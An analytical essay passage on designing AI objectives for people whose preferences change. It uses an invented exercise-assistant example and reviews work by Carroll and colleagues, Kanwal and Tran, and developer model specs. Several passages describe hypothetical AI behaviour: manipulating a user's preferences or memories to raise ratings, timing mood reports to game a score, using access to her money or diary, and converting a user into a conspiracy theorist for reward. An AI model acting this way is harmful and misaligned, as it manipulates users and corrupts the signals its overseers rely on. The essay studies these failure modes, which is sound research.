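To follow patients' corrected preferences, someone would have to find out what the patients would choose if they understood the options. The experiments with descriptions of trials suggest that most would refuse extra pain if all they gained was a less unpleasant memory. But a patient who knows that she tends to avoid check-ups might accept it, for the same reason that some people open savings accounts they can't withdraw from.

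Weighing the interests of a patient's different selves gives a similar answer to adding up the moments, but for a different reason. The self on the table loses a little, while the self who later decides whether to return and the older self whose cancer doctors might find could gain a lot. If the extension brings people back, it is worthwhile unless the self on the table gets nearly all the weight. If it only improves the memory, the answer depends on how much weight each self gets.

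On Russell's view, the choice should follow the patient's preference between the two futures, and a machine unsure of that preference would have a reason to ask her. The timing of the question would matter, because once the extra minutes of pain are over, she will mind them less if she is biased towards the future. A hospital that asked for approval only after the procedure would probably get it too easily.

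None of these standards explains by itself why a doctor should have to ask the patient before extending the procedure. If the machine were certain of her preference, or of the total pain, it could extend the procedure without asking and do just as well by these standards. Wright would object that this treats the patient's ability to choose as merely a means to her own good. On this view, her consent matters even when the doctor is right about what is best for her, and whichever evaluation of her life is correct.

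In practice, doctors may be able to avoid the conflict. Armitage notes that better pain relief during the worst part of the procedure would also improve the memory, and that the peak may affect memory more than the end does. This pain relief would reduce the total pain too, and a doctor could offer it openly without spoiling the effect.

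## Writing an objective for people who disagree with themselves

A developer who trains a machine to maximise something has to pick one of these standards, or some mixture of them. The machine is then scored on that choice, and some ways of raising the score don't help the person at all. The worst cases arise when her preferences change while the machine is working for her, because the machine can help to change them.

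### An exercise plan abandoned in March

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant in January to keep her exercising three times a week all year and to ignore her excuses. In March she tells it to stop. For the rest of the year, the assistant could:

- stop mentioning exercise
- keep pressing her to go
- suggest a shorter routine once, then leave her alone
- persuade her that fitness doesn't matter, so that she no longer feels guilty.

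The table gives each course an invented score out of 10 on five measures. The first two are how pleasant the months feel to Ruth and how pleasant she remembers them being. The other three are how much she approves of the assistant's conduct when we ask her in January, March and December. The December score depends on who Ruth has become by then, and the assistant's actions affect that.

| | Feeling at the time | Remembered feeling | January approval | March approval | December approval |
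|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Keep pressing | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Suggest once | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Persuade | 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

### Maximising feelings or memories

To maximise momentary utility, the assistant needs to know how Ruth feels throughout the day. It could ask her at random moments, or estimate her mood from her voice or her watch. Even with good data, it would struggle to work out whether exercise makes her feel better overall. Suppose each of her three weekly hours of exercise feels 2 points worse than staying at home, a loss of 6 points a week. She is awake for about 109 other hours, so exercise makes up for that loss only if being fit raises her mood by more than 6/109, or about 0.055 points, in each of them. The assistant could hardly detect such a small difference from one person's mood reports, so its decision would depend mostly on what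 its designers had assumed.

A machine that maximised this score hard would do more than choose workouts. Ruth's ambitions make her feel guilty when she misses a session, so the machine could raise her mood by talking her out of those ambitions. If the score came from her own reports, it could also learn to ask for them when she was cheerful.

Remembered satisfaction is much easier to measure, since it takes only one rating in December. The peak-end rule suggests some harmless ways to raise it, such as finishing each session with a few easy minutes. But an assistant that keeps Ruth's photographs, messages and exercise log can also affect what she remembers. It could send her a cheerful review of the year that left out the bad weeks, and her rating might rise even though her year had been no better.

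### Holding her to the plan

The assistant could instead treat the January request as a commitment and March as the lapse Ruth had warned it about. It would need little data, because she has told it what she wants. But if reminders failed, an assistant that maximised her January approval would have a reason to use any control she had given it over her diary or her money. It would also ignore a knee injury unless she had mentioned injuries in January.

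A more careful assistant would ask whether Ruth in January would have accepted her reason for stopping. It could check for present bias by asking about a session before it is due. The naive planner at the gym valued an immediate session at −1, but she values a session one period away at −16/2 + 30/3 = +2. She would cancel today's session and keep tomorrow's. If an injury raised the cost of exercise from 16 to 25, she would value tomorrow's session at −25/2 + 30/3 = −2.5 and cancel both.

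The assistant could therefore ask Ruth about the following week on Sunday, instead of ten minutes before a class. If she still wanted to stop, immediate temptation probably wouldn't be the reason. She might be exhausted and wrongly expect to feel that way all week. Or she might have changed her mind and decided that she has better things to do with her evenings, in which case it isn't clear why a request she made in January should overrule her.

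### Judging by a later self

We could let Ruth decide in December whether the assistant did the right thing. By then she will know how the year turned out, and hindsight ratings did lead an AI to give better shopping advice. But Ruth's assistant can change the person who gives the rating, whereas the shopping AI couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution.

In the table, persuading Ruth that fitness doesn't matter earns the highest December score, although she would have disapproved in both January and March. She need not believe anything false. She may know exactly how unfit she is, no longer mind, and sincerely thank the assistant for relieving her guilt, so giving her more facts before she rates it would not reveal a problem.

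The assistant doesn't need to plan any of this. If training rewards high December ratings, it reinforces whatever behaviour came before them, including behaviour that changed Ruth's wishes or her memories. We can't solve the problem by forbidding all influence, because a good coach would also change her. She might come to love running and be just as grateful in December, so the rating would be the same.

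### Keeping several answers open

A developer who can't decide which measure is right could have the machine treat all five as possible. If they are equally likely, the average scores are 5.0 for stopping, 5.6 for pressing, 6.2 for suggesting once and 6.0 for persuading. Suggesting once has the highest average, which seems sensible.

The result is fragile, because changing Ruth can raise three of the five scores. If a more persuasive assistant could bring her feelings, her memories and her December approval up to 10, persuading her would average 7.0 and the machine would choose it. Mixing several objectives gives little protection when changing the person raises most of the scores. The machine could instead choose the course whose lowest score is highest. That is again the single suggestion, with a minimum of 5, but under this rule one self with extreme views could block almost anything.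 Both rules also need the five scores to be on a common scale, and a person's choices don't provide one.

Russell's uncertain machine would ask Ruth what she wants. That works when it is unsure about a fact, such as whether her knee hurts. But Ruth has already given two conflicting answers about exercise, and even if she gave a third, the assistant would still need a rule for deciding which answer counts.

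### When the machine can change the judge

Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, which is much like Ruth's, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

Their model adds the person's state of mind, θ, to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, which already includes the state of the world, s. θ covers any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how she evaluates the AI's actions. An action can change both s and θ, so the reward she gives it now can differ from the reward she would give it after she has changed. If no way of behaving is best by the standards of every state of mind she could reach, the mathematics alone doesn't settle what the AI should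 do.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state he values this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further dose at +100. If the AI scores each step by how Bob feels about it at the time, and keeps showing him theories for H steps, its total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

If doing nothing scores 0, the AI gains by converting Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. If the final Bob judges everything, planning one step ahead is enough, because he approves of his own conversion.

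Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can get a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, then every best plan includes making the change. This is because a one-off loss of reward matters less as the benefits accumulate.

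Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help. Clickbait pleases users at first and then destroys their trust in the recommendations, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in every setting.

They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
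|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The AI makes her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI changes her in any way that raises the final score |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
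| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | The AI can do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for the future | The AI chooses clickbait and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
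| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

They liken recommendation systems that learn from clicks to the first objective, and the standard way of training chatbots on ratings to the second, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them. They show that even the third objective can give an AI a reason to influence people. Their example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

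Their own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". This means that in every state of mind the person could reach, they must judge the AI's behaviour to be at least as good as having no AI help. Among the behaviours that pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve by the person's judgement in one state of mind without making it worse by their judgement in another.

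For Ruth, doing nothing means that the assistant stops mentioning exercise. Suggesting a shorter routine once is better than this in January (5 against 2) and equally good in March (8 against 8). But the rule also counts the preferences of every Ruth the assistant could create, including one it could persuade to stop caring about fitness. If that Ruth would find even one suggestion tiresome, the assistant must stay silent. It then can't help Ruth as she is, because of preferences she would have only if it persuaded her.

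Each of the eight objectives fails in at least one of a handful of small, invented examples. None is therefore right for every setting, but the examples don't show how often the objectives would fail in practice. Better data wouldn't be enough to prevent these failures, because they occur even when the AI is assumed to know every reward function and how it will change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's numbers would fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the numbers don't capture what distinguishes a conversion from an education.

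They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. That hope is reasonable, but an AI system, unlike a friend, can be trained on millions of conversations to raise a score.

### Limiting how a machine changes people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, because doing nothing always passes its test. This is a little unfair, since the rule does prefer a better option whenever every self accepts it, but such options may be rare. Kanwal and Tran start from the premise that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should control how. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. The machine should maximise its best estimate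 of her well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The conflict between the layers, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** When she looks back at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a limit.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must stay close to where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences must not grow, on average.
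- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the machine is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The third constraint has two parts. If Δ(t) is the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the machine and under the baseline, then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

The first part limits the total influence, and Kanwal and Tran intend the second to limit its speed. But their Δ(t) measures how far her preferences have moved from the baseline by time t, so the second part limits that distance more directly than the speed.

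Several of these constraints would permit the assistant that persuades Ruth not to care about fitness. Her inner coherence has improved, because she no longer holds the value that her wants conflicted with. She endorses the result in December. The assistant has increased her factual errors only if it misled her, for example about the health risks. A machine unsure of what she wanted would have some reason to leave the question open, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for how strong that reason should be.

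The objective therefore relies mostly on bounded influence, which requires a baseline and a way to measure the distance between two sets of preferences. If the baseline is Ruth without an assistant, teaching her to love running may count as as much influence as persuading her to give it up. If the baseline is Ruth with a good human trainer, the assistant may be allowed to teach her to love running. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, and say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. So the designer has to decide which changes are good before setting the limit.

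Kanwal and Tran call their formulas a sketch, leave the limits and measurements to later research, and report no experiments. They suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a program someone uses briefly would need fewer safeguards than an assistant they use for years.

### Standards for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than try to satisfy the right set of preferences. The paper accepts that a reward function can work for a narrow task, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. An assistant that helps someone for years needs a different target, which the paper calls the normative ideal of a good assistant.

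A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. If her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It understands the values behind her requests and lets those values change through experience and reflection, but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people. The paper leaves the exact standards to negotiation among everyone affected.

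According to the paper, developers already do something like this. When raters compare two chatbot replies, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, rather than say what they want for their own lives. Their ratings are evidence about what counts as a good reply, and the developer uses them to teach the chatbot that standard.

In March, a good assistant would probably remind Ruth of what she said in January, ask what had changed, and then do as she asked. It would not talk her out of caring about fitness, even if she would thank it later. A standard has an advantage over the objectives above, because it can rule out manipulation without anyone measuring how far her preferences have moved.

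People who defend preferences can reply that we object to manipulative assistants largely because people don't want to be manipulated, so the standard may itself rest on preferences. They can also point out that, for Russell, preferences concern whole futures, and Ruth can prefer a future in which she changes her own mind to one in which a machine changes it for her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about influence. Its failures may therefore come from a gap in the model more than from a flaw in preferences.

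They can also point out that standards conflict. Respect for Ruth's values is a reason to remind her about exercise, even though respect for her autonomy is a reason not to. An assistant that weighed the two consistently in every situation might behave as if it had a utility function after all. The paper answers that rational behaviour doesn't require such consistency across situations, and that sensible weighing within each one can be enough.

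A third reply is that the machine could follow the preferences Ruth would have if she were better informed and had thought harder. The paper accepts this as a partial solution, but says it fails when someone's values really change, because neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. This objection seems right in Ruth's case if she simply cares less about fitness than she did in January.

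Both sides still face a difficulty. To train an assistant to meet a standard, developers would still rely heavily on people's judgements of its behaviour, and an assistant can learn to seem respectful. The paper also says the assistant must still learn what each user wants. The two approaches may be closer in practice than in theory, with standards limiting what the assistant may do to Ruth, while her preferences determine what it offers her.

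### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in and choose a role for the AI: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the AI disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

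One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's ambiguous messages mean anything. Each time, the AI says the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but weeks of them can stop the user from facing the truth, and rating replies one at a time will not show this.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to collect training data on users' well-being, from cheapest to most expensive. The first is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. The second is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The third is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes, preferring those that end in more clarity or less regret. Researchers could question consenting users days or weeks later and use established questionnaires such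 as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

If Ruth had chosen a coach in January, it could challenge her in March and remind her of her goal. She could then switch to the concierge, which would cancel her classes. The proposal thus lets Ruth's current choice override her earlier one. This protects her from a machine that overrides her refusals, but it offers little to people who want to be held to a plan, like the savers who chose accounts they couldn't withdraw from. A switch that took effect after a day might suit them better.

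Such a mode is open to the charge of paternalism, since a company would be deciding what is good for people and a coach's challenges could become coercive. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, can see what it is for, and can leave it. They concede that defaults, labels and the wording of menus would still steer people, and want auditors to check these too.

This answers the worry about coercion well, but the worry about values less well. Ruth can turn the coach off, but she can't decide what the company counted as well-being when it trained the coach. Training on lower regret also brings back the problem of the later self, because an AI can reduce regret by giving people better advice or by making them care less. Anderson and colleagues say that training should set explicit limits on manipulation, but they don't explain how a developer would detect it over months of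 conversation.

Other critics may say that long-term measurements are too noisy and too intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that these measurements are difficult and should be optional, but point out that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this. The mode they describe is still a proposal, and no trial has shown that it would leave people better off.

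### What developers have written down

Developers now publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and calls it "a crucial part of our model training process". OpenAI published a revised Model Spec in October. Both documents describe a character or a set of values rather than a formula to maximise, which makes them closer to a standard for an assistant than to any of Carroll and colleagues' objectives.

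The constitution, as quoted in Lawfare, lists values for Claude to weigh, including "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "individual wellbeing". In March, Ruth's autonomy is a reason to stop, while her long-term well-being may be a reason to encourage her. The values are in no particular order, and Lawfare objects that Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh them without much help. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, calls the list solid but "not really an answer". But a fixed ranking could require the same response whether Ruth was injured, tired or no longer interested.

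OpenAI puts more weight on what the user intends. Its Model Spec has five values, and the company calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes this value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

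Helping Ruth pursue what matters to her could mean respecting her long-term goal or her latest decision. A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants, so her January request is relevant context in March. OpenAI has said that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants them to follow a chain of command, which sets out whose instructions take priority, and cites human autonomy as a reason. An assistant that follows this approach should be wary of overruling Ruth for her own good.

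Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which Ruth had injured her knee would have this fault. It would be more useful to show what the assistant should do if she were healthy, well informed and simply fed up.

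These documents state what developers are aiming for, but Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

For an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI began collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle. Such a test could show whether a model gives Ruth the kind of reply its developers intended when she asks it to stop. Finding out whether she was better off in December, and how far the assistant had changed what she wanted, would take a trial of many months with a comparison group.
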